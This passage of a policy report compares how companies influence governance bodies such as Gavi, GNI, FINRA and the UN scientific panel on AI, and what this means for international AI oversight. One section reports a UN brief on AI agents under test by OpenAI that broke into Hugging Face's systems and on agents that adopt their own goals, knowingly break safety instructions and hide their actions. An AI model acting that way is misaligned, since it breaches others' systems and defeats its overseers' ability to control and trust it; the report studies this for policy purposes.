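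Gadinis argues that companies can't provide their own outside check against a written standard. His model is accounting. The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it among themselves. In 2001 it was replaced by a board of full-time members who had left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

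This is a good design, but its history supports the Standards Authority less than it seems to. By Gadinis's account, the club reformed only because the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it did, and the Authority's founders face no such refusal. His point about presidential control also applies to the SEC, so an American supervisor of an AI standards board could come under the same political pressure as an AI regulator. Giving the veto to regulators from several countries, as accounting does, would make it harder for any one president to control the board.

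The accounting model also shares a weakness with GNI, since companies still hire and pay the auditors who apply the standards.

### Five unresolved questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the FINRA model for the Council on Foreign Relations in July, before the federal plan stalled. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three thought the model could be reasonable but raised five questions its designers had to answer.

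1. **Independence.** Companies that pay their own evaluators resemble the banks and firms that paid agencies to rate their bonds, a practice that undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.
2. **National security.** A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and its findings could be secrets in themselves. If intelligence agencies get too close, it may become one of their branches without the usual protections. If they stay too far away, dangerous capabilities may go unexamined.
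3. **Legitimacy.** Allied governments will hesitate to accept standards from an American body that industry funds. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
4. **Access and talent.** Companies decide release by release what evaluators may see, under non-disclosure agreements, and they employ most of the people able to do the tests.
5. **Measurement.** There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the model.

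Most of these questions were still open after the autumn. The Standards Authority would depend on its founders' money. The accord calls for outside auditors but doesn't guarantee them access to any particular information. Putting the director of national intelligence in charge of the Force gives it people who can handle secret findings, but the public will probably see fewer of its findings as a result.

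Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want to protect independence by separating three jobs that the FINRA model combines: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies should not fund the definitions, but they could pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which would make the tools available to every evaluator.

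This is a sensible division because a bias in the definition affects every later test, and outsiders may not notice it. A company that pays for computers has fewer ways to bias the result. But neutral money is hard to find, because Congress can cut a public grant and a foundation has its own views, as the Gates Foundation's role at Gavi shows. A compulsory levy on AI companies would break the ban on industry money, but it might protect the standard-writers almost as well, since no company could threaten to withhold it. However they are funded, the standard-writers would still depend on the companies for information.

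### The regulator proposed in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in December would give oversight of frontier AI to a new public regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Companies would have no vote on the regulator's decisions but could still influence them in other ways.

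Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations. If developers choose and pay those organisations, the public system will have the same incentive that weakens GNI's assessments.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No voluntary body is likely to impose such a limit on its own members. But Gadinis's objection applies fully here, because a president who controlled the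 Commerce Department could use the same powers to punish a company he disliked or spare one he favoured.

Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028.

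## The UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI: influence without company seats

The United Nations has created two AI bodies in which companies have no vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve as individuals, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly conference that diplomats chair. Some panel members are company employees, and the panel relies heavily on what AI developers publish about their own models. Critics have found serious gaps in what the panel discloses, although some of them say these gaps are not evidence of capture.

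### Forty experts appointed by governments

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 panel candidates, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. He must consider governments' nominations but doesn't have to accept them. No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

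More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Most are academics. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

The Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine worried that a Russian-nominated expert might have a conflict of interest, Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at the state-controlled bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

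The panel writes one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. It presents the report at the Dialogue and can brief the General Assembly twice a year. It may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. Its job is to assess existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to inspect a model or demand a company's data.

### What members must disclose

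Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution doesn't specify who reviews these disclosures, when a member should step aside, or whether the public may read them.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. An assembly of member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves and then apply them.

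The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each expert but no declarations of interest. Four members work for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Counting Neznamov and a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, at least six of the 40 members work for companies that develop or sell AI. That is 15 per cent of a panel that reserves no seats for companies, whereas vaccine makers hold 7 per cent of the votes on Gavi's board.

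The comparison is imperfect because these six don't represent their employers, and nothing suggests that they take instructions from them. But in a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls its members "independent of any government, company or institution". That is hard to accept when a member's salary comes from a company the panel may have to assess. A member serving in a personal capacity doesn't have to defend her employer's position, but she may still be reluctant to anger the people who decide her next promotion.

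The panel's funding raises similar questions. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, provided the contributions are disclosed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel's first report named four funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report didn't include amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They call this a reason for more transparency, not evidence of capture. They have connections of their own, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher has received Omidyar money.

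Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. They want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee to review them, with rules on recusal.

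Recusal would be fairly easy on this panel, because its report covers seven broad areas, from education to security. The member from Google DeepMind, who leads work on healthcare, could write about medicine and stay out of any assessment of her employer's models.

### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times alleged conflicts of interest that go beyond members' current jobs. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose work it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the investigation.

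A tie to a company's funder is weaker evidence of company influence than a tie to the company itself, and its weight depends on what the funder stands to gain. An investor with shares in Anthropic profits if the company does well, but someone who gave money to OpenAI when it was a small charity may have no financial stake in it now and may have become a critic. The size and date of any payment to a panel member also matter, as does any say the donor had over the work.

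Acknowledging a conflict of interest is also different from admitting that it affected a finding. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts because some are expected to have them. If the panel had published its members' declarations, readers could have checked whether the ties had already been declared and whether anyone had acted on them.

The panel's first brief, published four days before the article appeared, also helps in judging the allegation because it concerns one of the companies. It examines an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the findings. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The graver concern was that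 current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief was too lenient on OpenAI. They said it treated a company's failure to secure and supervise its systems as an unexplained technical problem in the model, and looked for a technical fix when the law could hold the company liable. They also suspected that stories of uncontrollable agents help advertise the products.

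The objection is partly fair, because an agent, unlike its developer, cannot pay damages. But the panel named the security failures, and in its brief it discussed liability and traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". A company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to want a UN body to say that its training methods may produce disobedient agents. The brief is therefore poor evidence that the panel favoured OpenAI, or anyone who had funded it.

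### Why governments might press on the science

Oweke's June 2026 article is as concerned with governments as with companies. He argues that a scientific panel needs some contact with governments, or they will ignore it, but that too much will damage its credibility. At the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists still control the assessment of the evidence, but a full cycle takes six or seven years.

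The AI panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. During the negotiations, developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides readily agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies.

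The richer countries got most of what they wanted. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings, and the panel's secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But the UN's digital office coordinates that secretariat, a job that Oweke writes member states had been unwilling to give it. Tucker and colleagues want the office kept clearly separate from the scientists because it has its own policies to promote.

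Governments still have considerable power over the panel's future. In September 2027 they will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, and the resolution lets the General Assembly decide then whether the panel continues on its present terms. Its members will be about halfway through their three-year terms. If the panel has just embarrassed several large states, the General Assembly could narrow its mandate, and members may well consider this when they choose what to write about. Some governments have already said what they want from the panel. China, for instance, urged it to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue".

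Research grants are a less visible form of government influence. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) reports that Britain gave a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The government's first reason was its relationship with him as chair of a separate international report on AI safety. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British funding programme that pays for a research project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has been shown to check the roles in combination. The same concern applies to any expert who advises several bodies at once.

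### Who runs the Dialogue

The Dialogue is more open to companies and NGOs than the panel is, but diplomats control its agenda. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. For the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

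Companies and NGOs could attend if the organisers accredited them. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 non-state and international organisations. Giving each organisation one minute to speak would have taken nearly 17 hours.

Influence therefore depended more on the six months of consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains that the co-chairs also invited states and other participants to apply to help chair the thematic discussions. Helping to chair a discussion gives an organisation far more influence than sitting in the audience. Those with staff to spare have the advantage, as they do on the Global Fund's board.

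AfICTA (2026), an African technology industry association, published a joint business statement calling for a "pragmatic, implementation-focused" Dialogue that would help AI spread. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asked governments to commit to building technical, institutional and human rights capacity and to strengthen the UN human rights office. The co-chairs' summary, published in September, covers infrastructure, capacity, human rights and child protection. These themes are broad enough to include something each side asked for, so they are weak evidence of which side had more influence.

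The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could matter more. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into the September review. The co-chairs must take other participants' contributions into account, but only governments will agree on the understandings. The understandings won't bind companies, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has said it will not "cede authority over AI to international bodies".

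### Influence that needs no seat

Keeping company seats off the panel removes some forms of influence. No company can choose its own representative, replace one who leaves, or threaten to withdraw its vote. The limit of two members per affiliation also stops any one firm from filling the panel with its staff. But outsiders can't work out how many members could block a finding, because the preliminary report doesn't state how much agreement a conclusion needs. It notes only that "no member endorses every point".

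Members who work for companies can still argue for views that suit their employers. The day after the brief on OpenAI's agents came out, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Her employer may well agree, but several UN experts gave similar warnings, and a scientist could hold this view without working for a company. The influence of past jobs is even harder to assess. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, now directs a Chinese research laboratory. His background gives him useful knowledge of the industry and possibly some sympathy for it, and a ban on current company employees would not affect him.

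Companies also have another forum, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and ITU were assembling while the panel and the Dialogue were getting started. It was due to meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Common Dreams reports that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and that its members include Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission has no authority over the panel, but it gives a few executives direct access to presidents and to the head of ITU, which helped review the panel's candidates and supplies some of the panel's secretariat. Most of the 1,000 organisations at the Dialogue had no comparable access.

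Research funding affects the panel's work before it begins. Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, which favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society, and that some technology companies have been accused of suppressing unwelcome work by their own employees. A panel that summarises existing research will have the same gaps, even if none of its members has ever taken company money.

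Control of data about the models is probably the most important route left open to company influence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about what AI can do on evidence from developers or people close to them. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, gives an example. For its claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, the report cited two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's programme for the model. The blogger complains that the report cited nothing later than the April launch, though it came out almost three months afterwards.

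Those sources may have been accurate. Mozilla had at least used the model, and few outsiders can test an unreleased one. For its later brief on OpenAI's agents, the panel could also draw on an investigation by METR. That is better than relying on OpenAI alone, but METR also depends on the access companies allow. The panel can't change this under its present mandate. It could, however, mark which of its claims rest only on a developer's word, which would take very little work and wouldn't require anyone's consent.

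## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Companies' share of the seats on these nine bodies ranges from none to nearly half, but it is a poor predictor of how much they gained. Their control of information and their freedom to leave or sell elsewhere predict those gains better.

| Body | Who sits and votes? | Who prepares the agenda? | Who pays? | Who holds the information? | Who can stop a decision? | Who checks the result? |
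|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 10 donor votes, one of them for companies; 10 implementer votes, three of them for NGOs and communities | Board and committee leaders on paper, largely the secretariat in practice | Mostly rich governments | Secretariat and grant recipients | Any four members of either group | An inspector general who reports to the board |
| Gavi | 27 votes, including two for vaccine makers and one for NGOs | Secretariat, with the chair and vice-chair | Governments and the Gates Foundation | Vaccine makers, on their costs | Ten votes, or a supplier that won't sell | Donor governments' assessors; a Swiss authority, on the statutes |
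| COVAX | Gavi's board | Gavi's staff | Donors and richer participants | Vaccine makers, on who gets doses first | Governments and suppliers acting outside it | Evaluators hired by Gavi and ACT-A |
| EITI | 21 votes: nine for states, six for companies, five for NGOs, and the chair | Secretariat and a committee, for verdicts on countries | Governments and companies | Governments and companies in each country | Any nine votes, or five of the six companies | The members' meeting |
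| GNI | 13 votes: six for companies, three for NGOs, two for academics, one for investors, and the chair | The company and its assessor choose the cases | Companies pay their own assessors | The company under review | Any five votes, four companies, or the investor alone | Nobody outside GNI |
| FINRA | 23 votes: 12 public, 10 industry, and the chief executive | Staff, with advice from industry committees | Member firms, through compulsory fees | FINRA, which can inspect firms | A board majority, or the SEC | The SEC and the courts |
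| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Three companies | The companies | The companies, unless it runs its own tests | Any founder, by leaving | Nobody yet |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | Officials only | The Force's leaders, who hear from companies through an industry group | Taxpayers; each company for its auditor | The companies | A company can miss a deadline | Each company's auditor and directors |
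| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts, at least six from AI companies | The panel | Voluntary donors | AI developers | Unclear | Nobody reviews its findings; governments decide its future |

### Who decides what the board sees

On the boards that spend money, staff have more control over the agenda than companies do. In a 2026 report to its board, the Global Fund said that the Coordinating Group, which formally sets the agenda, keeps up with events through "regular engagement with management". The group therefore depends partly on the secretariat to know which topics need discussion.

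It also matters who employs the staff. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* covers 73 health partnerships, 63 per cent of which operate inside another organisation, most often an international one such as WHO. In DFID Health Resource Centre's *Global Health Partnerships, Increasing Their Impact By Improved Governance*, a 2004 report for the British aid ministry, Kent Buse warned that staff in this arrangement were likely to pay more attention to the employer that appraises them than to the partnership's board. At Roll Back Malaria, which WHO hosted, the secretariat at first reported to WHO managers, and other partners complained that the secretariat left them out of important decisions. Staff on loan from an AI company would face the same divided loyalty.

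Boards that judge companies have a different problem, which is that the companies can influence how they are judged. At GNI, the company helps choose which of its own decisions the assessor will examine. FINRA largely avoids this because its examiners decide what to inspect. The planned Standards Authority is closer to GNI, since three of the companies it would oversee are writing its rules.

### Few of these bodies can punish a company

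Bodies like EITI and GNI are often called multi-stakeholder initiatives. In them, companies, NGOs and sometimes governments agree on standards for their own members. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators?* (2017) catalogued 45 that work across borders. Two researchers separately recorded what each initiative published about its rules on its website, and a third settled any differences. All 45 initiatives then had a chance to correct their entries, and ten did.

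Forty-one of the 45 initiatives check whether members comply, but only 15 publish the results for individual members. Thirty-five have the formal power to punish a member. Two of those, the UN Global Compact and a scheme on security at oil and mining sites, don't require any outside check that could reveal a breach. The database records whether a power exists, not whether anyone has used it, so it probably makes the initiatives look stricter than they are.

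MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is much harsher. It covers 40 initiatives, including EITI and GNI. It draws on ten years of work, during which the organisation interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and observed some meetings. It concludes that the initiatives can help companies and their critics to learn and build trust, but are "not effective tools for holding corporations accountable". Eleven of the 18 initiatives that could discipline members published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured, in the previous five years, their effect on the people they were supposed to protect.

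MSI Integrity's report is good evidence that most initiatives are badly equipped to punish companies, but weaker evidence that they do no good, because an initiative that never measured its effects may still have done some good. MSI Integrity was also an advocate, and used the report to announce that it would now promote businesses that workers and communities own and govern.

*Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, includes a reply by an early board member of EITI and the Fair Labor Association, who argues that such initiatives were meant to provide a baseline. The founders may well have wanted that, but someone still has to enforce the baseline.

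Voluntary membership explains much of the weakness. Buse thought it might be impossible to compel a partner that had joined by choice, and noted that the early Gavi board's decisions did not bind the organisations represented on it. FINRA's members, by contrast, are required to join.

EITI's suspensions are a partial exception, but they also fit a pattern that MSI Integrity found in initiatives with government members. These initiatives put duties on the countries where multinational companies operate but not on the countries where they are headquartered, even though the headquarters countries usually have more power over the companies.

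### Counting the seats

Two counts of board seats in global health partnerships seem to differ on the share held by companies. *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* examined 18 partnerships with 274 board members in late 2017. On average, people from business held 23.7 per cent of the voting seats, and NGOs and affected communities held 10.3 per cent. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance*, published in November 2025, covers 73 partnerships with 1,001 seats. On average, companies and their associations held about 14 per cent of these seats, and NGOs and communities held about 13 per cent.

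Most of the gap comes from the choice of partnerships. The 18 came from a list compiled for *Gender blind?*, a 2017 study that left out any partnership without business on its governing body. The larger dataset includes 21 boards with no company members. The average company share on the other 52 boards is about 19 per cent. The remaining difference may be partly due to how independent members were counted. The earlier study sorted them by their current or latest employer, while the later one counted them separately.

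Boards also vary widely around the average. In the 2017 count, people from business held half the seats at the Medicines for Malaria Venture and 57 per cent at the TB Alliance, compared with 5 per cent at the Global Fund. The first two develop drugs. Buse cites Kettler and Twose, who argued in 2002 that political appointees would make it harder for such boards to choose projects on their merits. That argument is reasonable for a board choosing which drugs to develop, but not for one setting rules.

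The wealth gap on these boards is much clearer than any dominance by companies. In the 2025 dataset, people and organisations from high-income countries hold 69 per cent of the seats that can be assigned to an income group, and those from low-income countries hold 3 per cent. Companies from low-income countries have no seats. Global Health 50/50's *Boards for All?*, a 2022 review of more than 2,000 board members, found that nationals of high-income countries held about three quarters of the seats. But its sample combined partnerships with ordinary companies and NGOs, so it describes the whole field better than it describes mixed boards.

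*Seven habits of highly effective global public-private health partnerships* (Buse and Harmer, 2007) lists denying some groups a voice as one of the partnerships' bad habits. Buse and Harmer drew on evaluations of 23 partnerships, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Health Partnerships*. Nearly two decades later, the seat counts suggest that partnerships still deny some groups a voice.

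Outside health, companies don't dominate by number either. Of the 43 boards that MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center could compare, NGOs and similar groups were the largest bloc on 18 and industry was the largest on 16. But the most lopsided boards favoured industry. On three of them, including that of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, companies outnumbered every other group by at least four to one, and no voting rule offset the imbalance.

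### What NGO members can achieve

NGOs still rarely have a vote on international boards. According to *Civil society in global health policymaking*, a 2018 review, UNAIDS gives NGOs seats on its board but no vote, while WHO and the World Bank don't give them formal seats. The Global Fund's three votes for NGOs and communities are generous by comparison, and *Corruption risks in COVID-19 vaccine deployment* recommends them as a model for future schemes like COVAX.

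Most of the health partnerships seem to want NGOs for something other than oversight. *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* recorded what 18 partnerships said NGOs were for. Fifteen mentioned carrying out projects, 14 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned raising money. Only eight mentioned influencing global decisions, and five mentioned acting as a watchdog. About three quarters of the 31 board members from NGOs and communities came from international NGOs that helped to run the partnerships' programmes. A member whose employer depends on a partnership's grants has a reason to avoid criticising it.

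According to MSI Integrity, NGO members also struggle to restrain companies because they have less money, fewer staff and differing goals. They usually need company votes to change anything, while a company that likes the current rules only has to delay. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center add that some NGO members feel pressure to conform and others know too little about the industry.

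In the cases compared here, NGOs had their clearest successes outside the boardroom. Public criticism preceded both the vaccine makers' departure from Gavi's Executive Committee and the suspension of the Global Fund's deal with Heineken. Other factors may have decided each outcome, but there is no similar example of NGOs at GNI using their votes to get a published finding against a company.

The seats still have some value, because a member can read papers that campaigners never see and can warn colleagues before a decision is final. This influence leaves few traces, so a study based on public documents will probably miss it.

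### Four explanations for company influence

Companies' share of board seats does not seem to be the main cause of capture. A large bloc of seats makes it easier to stop a penalty, but companies can win good terms without one. At GNI, where companies have 46 per cent of the seats, no company has publicly failed an assessment. But FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, although industry governors hold 43 per cent of its seats. Vaccine makers had only 7 per cent of the votes on the board that governed COVAX, and they still obtained protection from legal claims.

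The source of money explains some of the difference between GNI and FINRA. Companies pay for the checking in both, but they choose who does it only at GNI. At Gavi, the board pays the companies, so their influence can't come from funding the board.

Control of information fits more of the cases. Gavi, COVAX, GNI and the UN panel all relied on companies for important facts that they could not fully check. Companies know little that the Global Fund's board needs, and nobody has shown that they steer it. But companies know their own business best in every case, which makes this explanation hard to test. Access to records also isn't enough by itself, since FINRA's examiners had it and still missed Madoff's fraud.

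Some boards buy from companies and others restrain them, which affects what the companies want and what the board can offer. Suppliers want a high price, while companies under review want a lenient verdict. A board that buys can use its orders to bargain, as Gavi did over rotavirus vaccine. A voluntary board that restrains companies can offer them little except a good reputation, and a company that no longer values that reputation can leave.

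Control of information and the freedom to leave therefore seem to matter more than board seats. This conclusion is tentative because the nine bodies are prominent cases, not a random sample, and one doesn't exist yet. The possible causes also tend to occur together. For example, GNI has many company seats, assessors paid by companies and information that companies control, so it is unclear from its record which of these produced the favourable verdicts.

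### How good the safeguards are

Recusal works well as a procedure. Gavi's 2025 minutes show manufacturers and public bodies regularly stepping aside, and the board still reached its decisions. The minutes can't show whether the outcomes would have differed if everyone had voted. Recusal also doesn't cover Gavi's discussions of strategy.

There is less evidence for independent members. They hold only 74 of the 1,001 health board seats in the 2025 dataset, and 57 of those 74 seats belong to people from high-income countries. Gavi and FINRA have many more independent members, but neither body's record shows what it would have decided without them. FINRA's public governors do show that the definition of independence matters a great deal.

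Counting votes by group stops a large bloc from outvoting a small one, and MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center see it as a way to offset unequal numbers. But it also gives companies a veto, as at GNI and EITI. Group voting suits a board that distributes money, where each side needs protection from the other. On a board that disciplines companies, it protects the companies most, unless the rules suspend their veto in disciplinary cases.

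Separate funding is promising, but the evidence is indirect. EITI stopped letting countries choose and pay their own validators, and later suspended Azerbaijan. Other rules had also changed by then, so the new system may not have led to the suspension. Requiring an outside auditor isn't enough. Thirty-eight of the 41 initiatives that check compliance require one, yet MSI Integrity points to factories that collapsed or caught fire after audits.

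A related idea is to limit the votes of large funders. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine international funds, including Gavi and the Global Fund, to work out how to pay for AI development in poorer countries. It recommends that no contributor hold more than 20 per cent of the votes. The cap is sensible, but it does nothing about the threat of large donors leaving. The boards of Gavi and the Global Fund still have to worry about that, even though no donor at either fund has more than 5 per cent of the votes. Velasco and colleagues call their lessons hypotheses that still need testing.

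Outside evaluation has the best record of changing who governs. In 2002 evaluators of Roll Back Malaria found that the partnership had no governance structure. By March 2003 it had a board with 18 voting members, and it later put the board's minutes and decisions online. Reviewers questioned early on whether two seats for developing countries on Gavi's board were enough when rich countries had three, and Gavi gave one of the rich countries' seats to developing countries. The members supported both changes, however. When members disagree, as the Global Fund's did over the size of its board, a problem can remain unsolved after several reviews.

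Outsiders need published papers to detect capture, just as researchers needed FINRA's register to study misconduct, though publishing them doesn't prevent capture by itself. The Fair Wear Foundation, which works on conditions in clothing factories, reports how each member company performs against each of its standards, so GNI does not have to anonymise its cases. Constituencies can also publish their own accounts. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) summarises the board's decisions and discussions for groups that were not at the meeting.

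Paying NGOs to take part can both help and harm them. *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* describes research on Global Fund grants for NGO advocacy in three former Soviet countries. The grants made the groups more professional, and governments had more confidence in them. But the groups also competed for the money, which caused resentment and weakened their joint campaigns. The research covered national campaigns rather than seats on a global board, where the problem would probably be similar. Giving each constituency a fixed sum that the board couldn't cut in response to criticism would reduce both the competition and any pressure to stay quiet.

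### Who paid for the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about how the health boards work comes from reviews that the bodies commissioned or carried out themselves. Because of this, the reviewers could interview members, read internal papers and sometimes watch meetings. But the body that commissions a review usually decides what it covers, and sometimes when it appears, as happened at the Global Fund.

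Buse and Harmer's findings have some of the same limits, since they rest on other people's evaluations. The large seat counts avoid this problem by using public documents, but these reveal little about influence. The researchers with the best access are therefore often the least independent. MSI Integrity had some access, since it observed meetings and interviewed members, and some independence, since the Open Society Foundations and the Hewlett Foundation supported its report.

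Michael Reich of Harvard organised a conference on health partnerships in 2000. In a paper for the National Academies' *Exploring Partnership Governance in Global Health* (2018), he wrote that he found it discouraging that major problems, "especially related to governance", still persisted 17 years later.

A better test of company influence would compare a body's decisions before and after it changed a single rule. Two changes are old enough to study. Vaccine makers left Gavi's Executive Committee in 2012, and EITI's international body began choosing validators in 2013. A researcher could compare Gavi's contracts, or EITI's verdicts, before and after those dates. The Gavi comparison would be harder because Gavi also began to bargain more aggressively in 2012, so prices might have fallen even if the manufacturers had kept their seat.

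## Which tasks of international AI safety coordination a mixed board could carry out

A mixed board could run a fund that helps poorer countries use advanced AI, with company members voting under rules like Gavi's. It could also run a system for sharing incident reports. Companies should advise on test standards without voting, and they should stay out of decisions on whether a particular model passes. No mixed board could order a halt to development at present, because that would require an agreement between the United States and China.

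### What researchers, governments and OpenAI have proposed

Ho and colleagues outlined four international bodies for advanced AI in 2023, but only the Frontier AI Collaborative draws on the example of the health funds. It would buy or develop AI systems and supply them to people whom AI companies serve badly, for example because no product works well in their language. Member states and development programmes would pay, and AI companies would provide the technology. The Collaborative would work with local businesses, NGOs and governments to find out what people need, and could also pay for training and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues describe it as a public–private partnership but don't say how its votes would be divided. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, and both companies might sell to such a body.

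A separate organisation would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance. Ho and colleagues model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Governments run all three. Companies and NGOs might belong to the new organisation, but Ho and colleagues cite Gavi and the Global Fund only as precedents for spreading access.

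Velasco and colleagues, whose Oxford comparison of nine funds produced the 20 per cent cap on any contributor's votes, also describe how a fund for AI could decide what to pay for. A country would prepare an investment case covering data, algorithms and computing power. A "parity board", presumably one with equal votes for contributors and recipients, would review the case with independent experts, who would also look for signs of capture. If the case succeeded, the country would get money for about 12 months, and more if the results were good. ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute, has proposed an alliance on computing power that also borrows from the health funds.

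Governments have asked for something with more authority. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) when it appeared on 21 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Neither the United States nor China signed. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to coordinate their standards. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That wording suggests a body made up of governments.

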